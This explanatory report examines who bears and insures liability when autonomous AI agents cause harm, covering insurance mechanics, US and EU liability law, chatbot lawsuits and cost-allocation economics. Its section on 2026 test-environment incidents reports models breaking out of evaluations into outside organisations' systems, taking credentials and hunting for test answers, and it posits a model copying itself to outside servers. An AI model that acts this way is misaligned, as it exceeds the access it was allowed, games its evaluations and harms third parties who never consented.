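# Who should insure against harms from autonomous AI systems, and how to price it

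## What does liability insurance do, and which AI harms could it cover?

A liability insurer charges a fee, called the premium, and in return pays what its policyholder legally owes other people for causing harm. Drivers, doctors and manufacturers buy liability insurance because a single accident can cost more than they can afford. Companies that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) have the same reason to buy it, and that reason is stronger now that AI systems take actions as well as answer questions. An autonomous AI system, or agent, pursues a goal it has been given by using software tools, online accounts and code that it writes and runs itself, often for hours and with little supervision. If it deletes a client's records, pays the wrong supplier or breaks into another company's computers, the law decides who bears the loss first. Insurance can then shift the cost to an insurer,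 and the price of the insurance may change how carefully people build and run these systems.

Most cases involve four parties. The developer trains an AI model and offers it to others. The deployer is a business that uses an AI system in its own product or operations, such as a bank that runs an agent on its customer service line. The user gives the system its tasks. The stranger is someone the system harms who has no contract with any of the other three. One company can hold several roles. For example, a developer that tests its own model is also the deployer and user, and anyone outside the company whom the model harms is a stranger.

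### How a policy works

A premium normally buys one year of cover up to a limit, the most the insurer will pay. The policyholder pays the first part of any loss, called the retention. Suppose a deployer has a limit of $10 million above a retention of $1 million, and a court orders it to pay a victim $6 million. The deployer pays $1 million and the insurer pays $5 million. If the court awards $15 million, the insurer pays $10 million and the deployer pays $5 million, made up of its retention and the $4 million above the limit. Lawyers' fees count against the limit in some policies and are covered on top of it in others. Exclusions remove whole kinds of loss from the cover, whatever their size, and some insurers now exclude AI.

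An AI system's harmful actions can go unnoticed for months, so a buyer should know whether its liability policy is "occurrence" or "claims-made". An occurrence policy covers events that happen in the policy year, even if the victim sues years later. A claims-made policy covers claims that arrive in the policy year, even if the event happened earlier, as long as it happened after a start date written into the contract. Suppose an agent enters a stranger's network in April 2026, the developer finds out in July, and the victim sues in February 2027. If the developer has occurrence cover, the 2026 policy would cover the claim. If it has claims-made cover, the claim would fall under the 2027 policy. If the insurer added an AI exclusion to that policy, the developer may have no cover unless it reported the incident before the 2026 policy ran out.

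Under either form, the insurer pays only what its policyholder legally owes. If no rule makes a developer liable for a certain harm, a liability policy pays nothing for it, however large the harm. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), by Cristian Trout, takes as a starting point that the extent of liability for an activity determines how far insurance can reach. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in AI insurance.) Victims also often depend on insurance to be paid, because a right to sue an uninsured company with no assets is worth little. By some estimates that Trout cites, liability insurers supply 90 per cent of all the money that reaches victims of torts, the civil wrongs for which courts award damages.

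First-party insurance, unlike liability insurance, pays for the policyholder's own losses, as health and property insurance do, and nobody has to sue or prove fault. If an AI agent damages a company's systems, the company can claim the cost of investigation and repair on its own cyber policy, if the policy covers such damage. Its insurer may then try to recover the money from whoever caused the damage. Trout argues that first-party cover also leaves policyholders with more reason to be careful than liability cover does, because an injured policyholder suffers in ways that money can't fully compensate, whereas liability cover is for harm to someone else.

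### Spreading losses and influencing care

People buy and defend insurance for two purposes that are easy to confuse. One is to compensate victims and spread losses. Suppose 1,000 deployers each have an independent 1 per cent chance in any year of causing a $1 million loss. Without insurance, each deployer faces either no loss or one that might put it out of business. An insurer that covers all 1,000 expects ten losses a year, and in about 19 years out of 20 the number will fall between four and 16. Insurance doesn't change the number of accidents, but it lets each deployer swap its small chance of ruin for a payment of $10,000 plus the insurer's costs and profit, and it gives each victim someone able to pay.

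The other purpose is to reduce accidents. Suppose one of these deployers could halve its risk, saving $5,000 a year in expected losses, with extra monitoring that costs $4,000 a year. An uninsured firm that can pay its debts has reason to buy the monitoring. A fully insured firm with a fixed premium would save nothing by buying it, so it has less reason to take care. This problem is called moral hazard. If the insurer can see the monitoring and cuts the premium by $5,000, the insured firm again has reason to buy it. Insurers also inspect policyholders, set conditions and refuse bad risks.

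Trout calls it a "net regulatory effect" when these efforts reduce harm by more than moral hazard increases it. He thinks this is possible only where something already distorts the policyholder's incentives, such as when a firm has too few assets to pay for the damage it might do. If a firm already took the right amount of care, an insurer could not improve on it. There is agreement that insurance sometimes has this effect, but not on how often or under what conditions. An AI insurance policy can therefore compensate victims without improving safety, so evidence that it compensates them is not evidence that it reduces harm.

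### Customers and strangers

How much liability is needed depends partly on who gets hurt. The victim of a product accident is a customer of the company whose product caused the harm, while the victim of a non-product accident is a stranger. Trout classifies accidents by this distinction and by the size and frequency of the loss, and gives an example from advanced AI for each combination.

| | Product accident | Non-product accident |
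|---|---|---|
| **Small and frequent** | A consumer follows faulty advice from an AI model and suffers a minor harm | A model reproduces a stranger's copyrighted material |
| **Rare, sudden and above $100 million** | A firm uses another firm's coding agent, which puts a bug into a core technology platform and causes widespread shutdowns | A model still in testing copies itself to outside servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down |

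Customers have some protection apart from the courts because they can bargain over who bears a loss, pay less for a product they think unsafe, or switch to a competitor. In the simplest economic models, these pressures serve much of the purpose of liability, but they weaken when buyers cannot judge how safe a product is, as is true of most people who buy AI. Strangers to the transaction have none of these options. Trout therefore expects insurance to add the most for rare, very large accidents that harm strangers.

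Some accidents will fall into more than one column. In the coding-agent example, the firm that bought the agent is a customer of the developer, but the businesses that go offline with the platform may have no contract with the developer. One bug could lead to a contract dispute between the firm and the developer, as well as thousands of claims from the other businesses. The firm and the other businesses might have to rely on different legal rules, and their claims might fall under different policies.

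### The test-environment incidents of 2026

When Trout wrote, a model that commits cybercrimes while still in testing was hypothetical. In July 2026 two developers disclosed milder cases. OpenAI (2026) reported on 21 July that models it was testing for hacking ability had left an isolated environment and broken into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The models were looking for the answers to the test. A week later OpenAI added that the models had also got into four accounts on four other services, and that it had seen no evidence of wider damage to those providers.

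The news led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases, the earliest from April, in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. In the most serious, the models took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Another victim was a security company that the model had not been trying to attack and had no prior information about. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions. An outside contractor, Irregular, supplied the test environments, and Anthropic attributes the open internet connection to a misunderstanding between the two firms, so a court asked to divide the blame would have to consider the contractor too.

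In September, OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) for models that had entered Australian government websites in June. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that one target was a data portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The agents did not reach individuals' medical records. Officials learned of the breaches almost three months after they happened.

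All these victims were strangers to the developer, in that none was harmed while using its product as a customer. The victims seem to have paid their own costs at first. Hugging Face had to contain the intrusion and reconstruct more than 17,000 actions by the agents. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the agents' records and commit $100 million worth of computing power to building cyber defences. OpenAI had publicly agreed to neither, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*, though it did give Hugging Face access to its restricted security programme. In their July disclosures, the two developers offer help with repair but do not mention compensation. In Australia, OpenAI promised money for cyber defences and a local response task force, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website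 hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026).

Very little of this would trigger a liability policy. Standard policies do not reimburse voluntary payments by the policyholder, so OpenAI would normally have to pay for a gift of computing power or a fund for Australia itself. Hugging Face had also made no legal claim, despite having an obvious grievance and OpenAI having admitted the facts, so a liability insurer had nothing to pay. Asked on CNN whether the company might sue, Delangue replied "We don't want to" and added that a startup of about 200 people did not necessarily have the legal resources (Novak, 2026, *Hugging Face Doesn't Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million*).

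Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a New York non-profit, did sue OpenAI, on 29 September. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the group wants a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering computer systems without authorisation. Hugging Face is not a party, and OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". The group asks for no damages, so an insurer would have no award to pay even if it won, though some policies might cover OpenAI's legal costs. The European Commission may also open investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, with possible fines of up to 3 per cent of yearly sales, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Fines do not compensate victims, and many legal systems forbid insurers to cover them.

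The largest cost anyone has estimated fell on OpenAI itself. Its staff said the investigation used 3 million hours of processor time, which three infrastructure experts consulted for *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) valued at between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI may have diverted that computing from its research budget rather than bought more, but either way it is a first-party loss that only first-party insurance could cover. It is unsettled whether cyber policies will do so. *When AI Becomes the Threat Actor* (Clyde & Co, 2026) expects legal responsibility to stay with the organisations that develop, deploy or control AI systems, but leaves open whether cyber insurers will treat an intrusion by an AI model as an ordinary cyber event.

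The known losses from these incidents fall far short of Trout's $100 million threshold. Delangue requested $100 million, but that figure did not measure the damage. An insurer would do better to treat the incidents as near misses, because the same failure in a hospital's or bank's network could have cost far more, and the victims would have had good reason to sue.

### What no policy can cover

Insurance covers accidents, so a policyholder cannot insure against harm it intends to cause. Paying for planned harm would encourage more of it, and an insurer cannot estimate how likely a customer is to do wrong deliberately. Trout writes that "insurers will never replace the police." The exclusion applies to whoever intended the harm, so a user who deliberately uses an agent to harm someone is not covered, but a developer whom the victim sues for carelessly making the attack possible may well be.

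Intent is harder to establish when an agent causes the harm. The break-in looked like a deliberate crime to Hugging Face, and Forlini notes that it is legally unsettled whether an agent counts as a separate entity or an extension of the company. If courts attributed an agent's aims to its developer, an exclusion for intentional acts could remove cover for the cases that third parties most fear. The incidents are better read as accidents, since no one at either developer chose the targets. But both developers had deliberately run their models without the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do, and an insurer facing a large claim would certainly raise that.

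The size of a loss also limits what insurance can cover. Insurers can pay only as much as their capital and reinsurance (insurance that insurers buy) allow. Losses above the limit of the cover fall on the policyholder, or on the victims if the policyholder goes bankrupt. In practice, less cover is available than insurers could provide in principle. According to EconoFact, the Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI could not buy as much cover for emerging AI risks as its possible litigation might require. More capital could increase the cover available, but no amount would cover an accident that crippled a country's economy or killed a large part of its population, because the insurers' own assets would be among the losses.

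Some harms are too diffuse to produce a liability claim, which requires a claimant who can show a loss and trace it to a defendant. Suppose agents from many developers fill public forums with plausible falsehoods, and people gradually stop trusting what they read there. The harm may be large, but no reader could put a figure on their share of it or say whose agent caused it. Class actions can combine many small losses into one case, but they do little when nobody can identify the source. No developer is then liable, so insurers have nothing to pay and no reason to charge for the risk.

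## Who is legally liable when an autonomous AI system causes harm?

When a victim can trace a loss to a particular AI system, several companies may each be liable for part of it. In the United States, liability depends mostly on state tort law, which judges have developed case by case, and few of those cases involve AI agents. A hypothetical accident shows how the rules might apply.

Suppose a hospital buys a purchasing agent from an AI developer, and a clerk tells the agent to cancel duplicate orders. Two wards have each ordered the same blood thinner from the same supplier, and the agent mistakes the second order for a duplicate and cancels it. One ward runs out. A patient there gets a dose hours late and has a stroke, which costs $5 million in care, lost earnings and suffering. The hospital also spends $40,000 on emergency deliveries. The hospital is the deployer and its clerk is the user.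 The patient is the hospital's customer but has no relationship with the developer.

The patient cannot sue the agent, because AI systems are property under current law and have no legal duties of their own. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) makes this point, and Idaho and Utah have passed statutes that deny AI systems legal personhood. So any compensation has to come from a person or a company.

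### Negligence

To win a negligence claim, the patient must prove that a defendant owed a duty of reasonable care, failed to take that care, and thereby caused the injury. Duty is usually easy to prove when someone is physically hurt. Under the Restatement of Torts, a summary of US law that courts often follow, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily owes reasonable care.

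In 1947, Judge Learned Hand expressed the test for negligence as a formula. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if its burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, times the size of the loss, L. Suppose it would cost a hospital $20,000 a year to have a pharmacist check every cancelled drug order, and that without the check there is a 1 per cent chance each year of a $5 million injury. P times L is $50,000, which is more than $20,000, so a hospital that skips the check is negligent. Juries seldom see figures this neat, but lawyers on both sides use this kind of reasoning.

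Causation requires that the injury would not have happened without the careless act, and that a reasonable person would have foreseen that kind of harm. An AI system's autonomy makes foreseeability harder to establish. Mukherjee and Chang argue that the developer, the deployer and the user can each say that the system acted independently and that they neither intended nor expected what it did. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from pleading that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else was more at fault.

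The patient has an easier negligence case against the hospital than against the developer. Hospitals have long-established standards for keeping essential drugs in stock, and running out of a blood thinner falls short of them. To prove the developer careless, the patient would have to show what a competent developer does before selling a purchasing agent, and most of the evidence would be in the developer's test records.

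### Three kinds of product defect

Product liability is another way to hold the developer liable. A company that sells a defective product is liable for the injuries the product causes, and since the 1960s courts have allowed injured bystanders as well as buyers to sue. US law recognises defects in manufacturing, design and warnings.

A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design, such as a crack in a bottle. The seller is liable no matter how careful it was. The idea fits AI badly because every customer of a given model gets an identical copy. A corrupted copy might qualify, but an agent that cancels the wrong order is probably running exactly as its developer built it.

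A product has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design could have reduced its foreseeable risks, and leaving that design out made the product unreasonably unsafe. Under this risk-utility test, the patient might propose an agent that asks for human approval before it cancels an order for medicine. The developer could reply that an agent that stops for approval at every step would be useless. The patient could answer that requiring approval only for drugs would slow the agent only slightly and prevent the worst accidents. California law, which is where many of the suits against OpenAI are pending, makes design defects easier to prove. Plaintiffs there can show either that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect or that its design caused the injury, in which case the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

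National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) doubts that the test can work for language models, because nobody can trace an output to a particular piece of programming or say exactly what should have been different. This objection is strong when the alleged defect is inside the model, but weaker for agents, because much of an agent's safety depends on ordinary software around the model. That software determines which accounts the agent can reach, what needs approval, and whether anyone can undo its actions. An engineer can describe an alternative to any of these and estimate its cost.

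A warning defect is a failure to tell users about a foreseeable risk that reasonable instructions would have reduced. If the developer's tests had shown that the agent confused repeat orders with duplicates, and the developer had sold it without warning users, the patient would have a good claim. A warning does not excuse a design that the developer could easily have made safer.

Lawyers file design and warning claims under "strict liability", but both depend largely on what was reasonable, so they overlap with negligence. Plaintiffs usually plead strict liability and negligence together. In the *Raine v. OpenAI* complaint, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide allege a design defect and a failure to warn, each under both theories.

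### Is software a product?

These product rules apply only if the thing that caused the harm is a product. The Restatement's basic definition is tangible personal property distributed commercially, which fits a car better than an agent running in a data centre. Courts have typically treated software as a service, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article from a University of Minnesota law journal, so it is unclear whether strict liability applies to language models. The National Law Review notes that OpenAI has called ChatGPT a "software based service" in its court filings. If a court treated the AI system in the hospital case as a service, the patient would have to prove negligence, meaning that someone was careless.

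Product liability would also do little for the victims of the 2026 test-environment break-ins, because the developers were running the models themselves and nobody had sold anything that injured its buyer or a bystander. Those victims would have to rely on negligence or on laws against unauthorised computer access, many of which require intent. At least one state, Iowa, is trying another approach. Its attorney general sued OpenAI in October 2026, and Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the complaint has a separate count over the company's testing of autonomous agents.

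### The chatbot cases

The leading US ruling on whether an AI system counts as a product is in Garcia v. Character Technologies. Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son Sewell Setzer III died by suicide. On 21 May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed, including the wrongful death claim, but dismissed a claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress, as Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) reports. The judge treated the chatbot as a product because Garcia's complaint concerned the app's design features rather than the ideas its characters expressed. She also kept Google in the case, partly on the theory that it had supplied a component. That theory may also matter to other developers whose models are built into other companies' products.

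Garcia is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. The judge was ruling on a motion to dismiss, a stage at which courts assume the plaintiff's allegations are true. Other courts need not follow a trial judge's ruling. The parties later settled, so no jury heard the evidence and no appeals court reviewed the judge's reasoning.

The suits against OpenAI may produce a more authoritative answer. On 3 February 2026, San Francisco Superior Court's order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* joined 12 California cases so they could be handled together. The plaintiffs who requested this allege that ChatGPT fostered psychological dependency by remembering intimate details, imitating human empathy and agreeing too readily with users. OpenAI supported the request, but Raine's parents and First County Bank opposed it. The bank is suing for the estate of Suzanne Adams, who was killed by her son, Stein-Erik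 Soelberg. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes an October 2026 suit by the parents of a woman with epilepsy over a schedule for reducing her medication, which they say ChatGPT designed. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* reported that families in the San Francisco proceedings were still finding out whether the law could hold the company responsible.

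Soelberg's estate has also sued in federal court over his suicide. In April 2026 a judge refused to pause that case while the state courts dealt with his mother's death, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Two courts may therefore decide whether the same conversations made OpenAI liable, one for the death of a user and the other for the death of a third party.

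Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June, according to Bernard and Hendrix. Texas sued that month too, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. The eight states mainly allege that OpenAI misled the public about safety. Those claims rest on consumer protection law, which doesn't require a state to prove that ChatGPT caused any particular death. A victory for the states would therefore leave open whether ChatGPT was defective and whether it caused the harms alleged by private plaintiffs.

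Causation is a central dispute in the private cases. OpenAI says that ChatGPT told Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025). Chatbot makers also invoke the First Amendment's protection of free speech, and may invoke Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for content that others supply. These defences would probably matter less in the hospital case, because cancelling an order is an act rather than an expression of ideas. A log would record when the agent cancelled the order, but the patient would still need a doctor to testify that the late dose caused the stroke.

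Injured people also need a defendant that can pay. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that Character.AI, worth more than $1 billion in 2023, entered Chapter 11 bankruptcy in October 2026 and is looking for a buyer. Bankruptcy normally halts lawsuits against a company and leaves injured people to share what remains with its other creditors, although the company's liability insurance may still compensate the injured.

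### When a deployer's system speaks or acts

Deployers have had little success blaming the software. In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a discounted bereavement fare after travelling. The airline's policy, set out elsewhere on the site, did not allow this. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia understood Air Canada to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected the argument, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded about C$650 in damages. The tribunal reasoned that a company is responsible for the information on its website, whether it comes from a person or a program. The decision binds no other court, but this reasoning is simple enough for others to adopt.

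Contract law leads to a similar result for agents that trade. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can form a binding contract even if no person reviewed it. The hospital's supplier would argue that it had the right to rely on a cancellation from the hospital's account. The patient and the hospital are unlikely to recover much from the supplier unless it had reason to suspect a mistake.

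Employers face a stricter rule for human staff. Under respondeat superior, an employer is liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it hired and supervised them carefully. If the clerk had carelessly cancelled the order by hand, the hospital would owe damages. When the agent cancels it, the rule does not clearly apply, because the agent is not an employee and cannot commit a legal wrong. The patient would have to show that a person was at fault, perhaps the clerk who gave a vague instruction or the manager who let the agent cancel drug orders unsupervised. So a hospital that replaced clerks with agents might face less liability for the same mistake. Courts could remove that difference by treating agents like employees, but they have not settled whether to.

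The company that supplied the software can also be liable. Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software screens job applicants, after more than 100 employers that used it had turned him down. He alleges discrimination by race, age and disability. US employment discrimination laws cover an employer's agents as well as the employer, and in July 2024 a federal judge in California let the main part of his case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, because they had given it the traditional task of rejecting candidates. In May 2025 she allowed the age claim to go forward on behalf of other applicants over 40. That group could be very large, since Workday had told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period at issue. The rulings concern discrimination statutes and do not decide whether anyone discriminated, but they show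 that a software company can become directly liable by taking over a decision that its customer used to make.

### Misuse by the user

A developer or deployer will often blame whoever gave the system its instructions. In most states a jury can divide responsibility by percentage, and a victim who was partly to blame recovers less. For third parties who did nothing wrong, the division matters mainly when one of the defendants cannot pay.

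Suppose a jury finds the hospital 70 per cent responsible, because its clerk had switched off an approval step, and the developer 30 per cent. If both can pay, the hospital owes $3.5 million and the developer $1.5 million. If the hospital is bankrupt and has no insurance, the outcome depends on state law. In states where each defendant owes only its own share, the patient gets $1.5 million. Where liability is joint, the developer may have to pay the full $5 million and then try to recover the hospital's share. Under California's general rule, defendants are jointly liable for economic losses such as medical bills, but only for their own share of pain and suffering. If $4 million of the patient's loss were economic, the developer could owe $4.3 million there. An insurer pricing the developer's policy would need to know which rule applies and how well insured the developer's customers are.

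A developer may still be liable after a user switches off a safeguard, because sellers must design for misuse they can foresee, and busy clerks predictably turn off steps that slow them down. Mukherjee and Chang describe a case in which the user does too little to be at fault. A user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates other agents that copy protected material on a large scale. The usual grounds for copyright liability are hard to apply because the user gave a lawful, general instruction and could not supervise what followed.

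The developer's connection to the harm is weakest when someone uses its system to commit a deliberate crime. Courts often treat an intentional crime as breaking the chain of causation, unless the defendant had reason to expect it. A widow whose husband died in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University says that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. OpenAI responds that it could not have known the gunman's intentions and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The widow has also had to argue that the First Amendment does not protect the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

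Some plaintiffs therefore use an older claim called negligent entrustment, which applies to someone who hands a dangerous thing to a person they know, or should know, is likely to misuse it, such as a car to a drunk friend. The suit over the Florida shooting includes this claim, and it is the first count in Edelson's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a complaint filed in San Francisco. These claims depend heavily on what the developer knew about the particular user, so the monitoring that helps a developer stop misuse also creates evidence that the developer knew about the misuse.

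### How contracts move the loss

Tort law determines what the patient can recover, while the contract between the hospital and the developer determines much of what they can recover from each other. The contract also determines whether the hospital can recover the $40,000 cost of emergency deliveries, because US tort law generally doesn't let buyers recover purely financial losses caused by a product that didn't work properly.

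Vendors limit what they owe customers in three main ways. A disclaimer removes promises about quality, usually by offering the service "as is". A liability cap sets the most the vendor will pay. An indemnity is a promise by one party to cover certain claims that outsiders bring against the other. OpenAI's consumer terms of December 2024 capped its liability at $100 or the customer's payments for the service over the previous 12 months, whichever was greater. OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard terms for businesses in 2025 set the general cap at a year's fees, with exceptions. Both companies promised to defend business customers against claims that the vendor's services infringed intellectual property, but neither made a similar promise for bodily injury. OpenAI's 2023 business terms also required customers to indemnify it against outsiders' claims related to applications they had built on its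 models. Vendors revise these terms often, and large customers negotiate their own.

Suppose the hospital pays the developer $200,000 a year under terms like these. If the patient sues only the hospital and wins $5 million, the hospital can recover at most $200,000 from the developer, even if the agent was badly designed. But the patient never agreed to the cap and can sue the developer for the full $5 million. Courts once protected manufacturers from lawsuits by people who had not bought from them directly. New York's highest court abandoned that rule for negligence in 1916, in a case about a car with a defective wheel, and other states followed. If the hospital had promised to indemnify the developer, the developer could try to recover the $5 million from the hospital. The hospital could pay only from its assets and insurance, and many liability policies exclude debts that the policyholder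 took on by contract.

A liability cap in a contract protects a developer considerably from its customers' losses but very little from claims by third parties. A deployer that has signed a vendor's standard terms may bear almost all of the risk of the vendor's mistakes, and the vendor's insurance may not cover them.

### The European Union's new product rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) treats software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, and developers of AI systems as manufacturers. It exempts free and open-source software that its makers supply outside any commercial activity. The directive covers products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Earlier products stay under the old rules, but a substantial update can count as a new product, so systems that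 change often may soon come under the directive.

Under the directive, the victim must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. When courts judge this, they must take into account the product's ability to learn after release. If the defect comes from an update, or from the lack of a necessary safety update, a manufacturer that still controls the software cannot avoid liability by showing that the product was safe when it was sold.

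Two further rules help victims who struggle to prove what went wrong inside a complex system. A victim who presents a plausible claim can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose that evidence, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the victim need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. Defendants can rebut any of these presumptions.

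If the hospital were in Munich and had bought its agent in 2027, the patient could claim against the developer for the stroke. Under the directive, no contract could limit the developer's liability to the patient, and the hospital's carelessness would not reduce the patient's claim. If the developer were outside the EU, the patient could claim against its importer or authorised representative in the EU. The hospital could not use the directive to recover its $40,000, because only natural persons can claim, and only for injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. Property and data used only for professional purposes are excluded. The hospital would be liable as a manufacturer only if it had substantially modified the agent.

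The patient could also have a claim against a company further up the supply chain. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) imagines a South-East Asian firm that builds a medical chatbot on an American company's open model, and considers the model supplier's liability unsettled. Within its territory, the directive partly settles this. A company that makes a defective component, which can be software, can be liable along with the manufacturer that built it into the finished product.

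In the EU, each country's own law still governs claims against careless deployers. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier for victims to prove that someone's fault had caused an AI system's output. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 after member states and the Parliament had not agreed on it.

### Bills in the United States

The closest American counterpart is the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced in September 2025. It would define AI systems as products. Developers would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken express promises, and products that were defective and unreasonably dangerous. Deployers would be liable when they substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it, according to PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*. Injured individuals, state attorneys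 general and the US attorney general could sue within four years. Suits could cover harm from before the law passed, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*. That would worry insurers, because they could not charge retroactively for the added risk.

The U.S. Senate's *S. 2937* (2025) also has a title on "unconscionable liability limitations", aimed at contract terms that waive too much. Under the bill, the patient in the hospital case would not have to argue over whether the agent is a product. The bill might also weaken the developer's $200,000 cap. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that the bill would override state law only where the two conflict, so state law would still mostly govern the hospital's own carelessness. In late August 2026, PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* still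 listed the bill as introduced.

Other proposals differ on how much liability developers should bear. A 2025 Rhode Island bill proposed strict liability for developers of certain models when the models injured people who were not users. In Congress, Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, also from 2025, would have protected developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers used their systems, provided that the developers published technical details.

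Congress could also override state law without creating new liability rules. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal from the budget bill. That December President Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asking his advisers to draft legislation that would override them. An executive order cannot repeal state tort law, so the rules governing the patient's claim stayed in place. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list last updated on 3 August, included one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent.

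## Which party should carry the cost and buy the cover?

State law, the contract and the available evidence would determine how much of the stroke patient's $5 million the hospital and the developer each pay. Economists who study accident law ask instead how liability should be divided to minimize the total cost of accidents and of preventing them. The answer also affects who should hold the policy, because the liable company usually buys the liability insurance.

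### The cheapest cost avoider

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed that a loss should fall on the party that can avoid it at the lowest cost, counting both the price of precautions and the harm that remains. He called this party the cheapest cost avoider. It need not be the party that behaved badly or the one that physically caused the harm.

Suppose 1,000 deployers use the same AI model to place orders with suppliers. Each has a 2 per cent chance every year of a bad order that causes a $500,000 loss, so the expected annual loss is $10,000 per deployer, or $10 million in all. The developer could retrain the model, which would halve the chance of a bad order for every deployer. Each deployer could halve its own chance by having a person review the orders, or halve the size of the loss by capping what the model may spend.

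| Precaution | Who can take it | Yearly cost | Yearly saving if taken alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining the model | Developer | $2 million | $5 million |
| Human review | Each deployer | $8,000 each | $5,000 each |
| Spending cap | Each deployer | $500 each | $5,000 each |

Human review costs more than it saves, so nobody should do it. Retraining and the cap are both worth the money. Only the developer can do the retraining, and the deployer should set the cap because it knows how much the business normally spends.

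The savings overlap, however. With both precautions, each deployer has a 1 per cent chance of losing $250,000, and the expected loss for all 1,000 is $2.5 million. Adding retraining to the caps therefore saves $2.5 million, not $5 million. That is still more than the $2 million cost of retraining, and the total bill with both precautions falls from $10 million to $5 million ($2 million for retraining, $0.5 million for the caps and $2.5 million in losses). If retraining cost $3 million, it would be worth doing only if the deployers had no caps. So it can be a mistake to look for a single cheapest cost avoider, because the value of one party's precaution depends on what the others have already done.

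### Bargaining, and why strangers need a rule

When companies can make contracts with each other, it may not matter much which of them the law initially makes bear a loss. The economist Ronald Coase made this argument in 1960. An online essay, *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)*, illustrates it with a steam train that sets fire to crops beside the track. Suppose the cheapest way to prevent fires is for the farmer to plant clover, which burns less easily. A farmer who bears the losses will plant it. If the railway has to pay for burnt crops, it can save money by paying the farmer to plant clover. The farmer plants clover under either rule, but is richer when the railway is liable.

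The developer and the deployers could make similar deals. If the deployers bear the losses, the developer can retrain the model and charge each deployer $2,000 more a year. A deployer with a spending cap saves $2,500 and comes out ahead. If the developer bears the losses, it can make the cap a condition of using the model, or offer a discount to deployers that set one.

Real negotiations are less reliable. Deployers cannot easily check whether retraining worked, and a small business won't hire a lawyer over a $2,500 risk. It will usually accept the vendor's standard terms, which tend to leave losses with the customer even when only the vendor could have prevented them. Retraining also improves the model for every customer, so each deployer would rather let the others pay. The deployers with caps could fund it themselves only if at least 800 of them contributed everything they stood to save.

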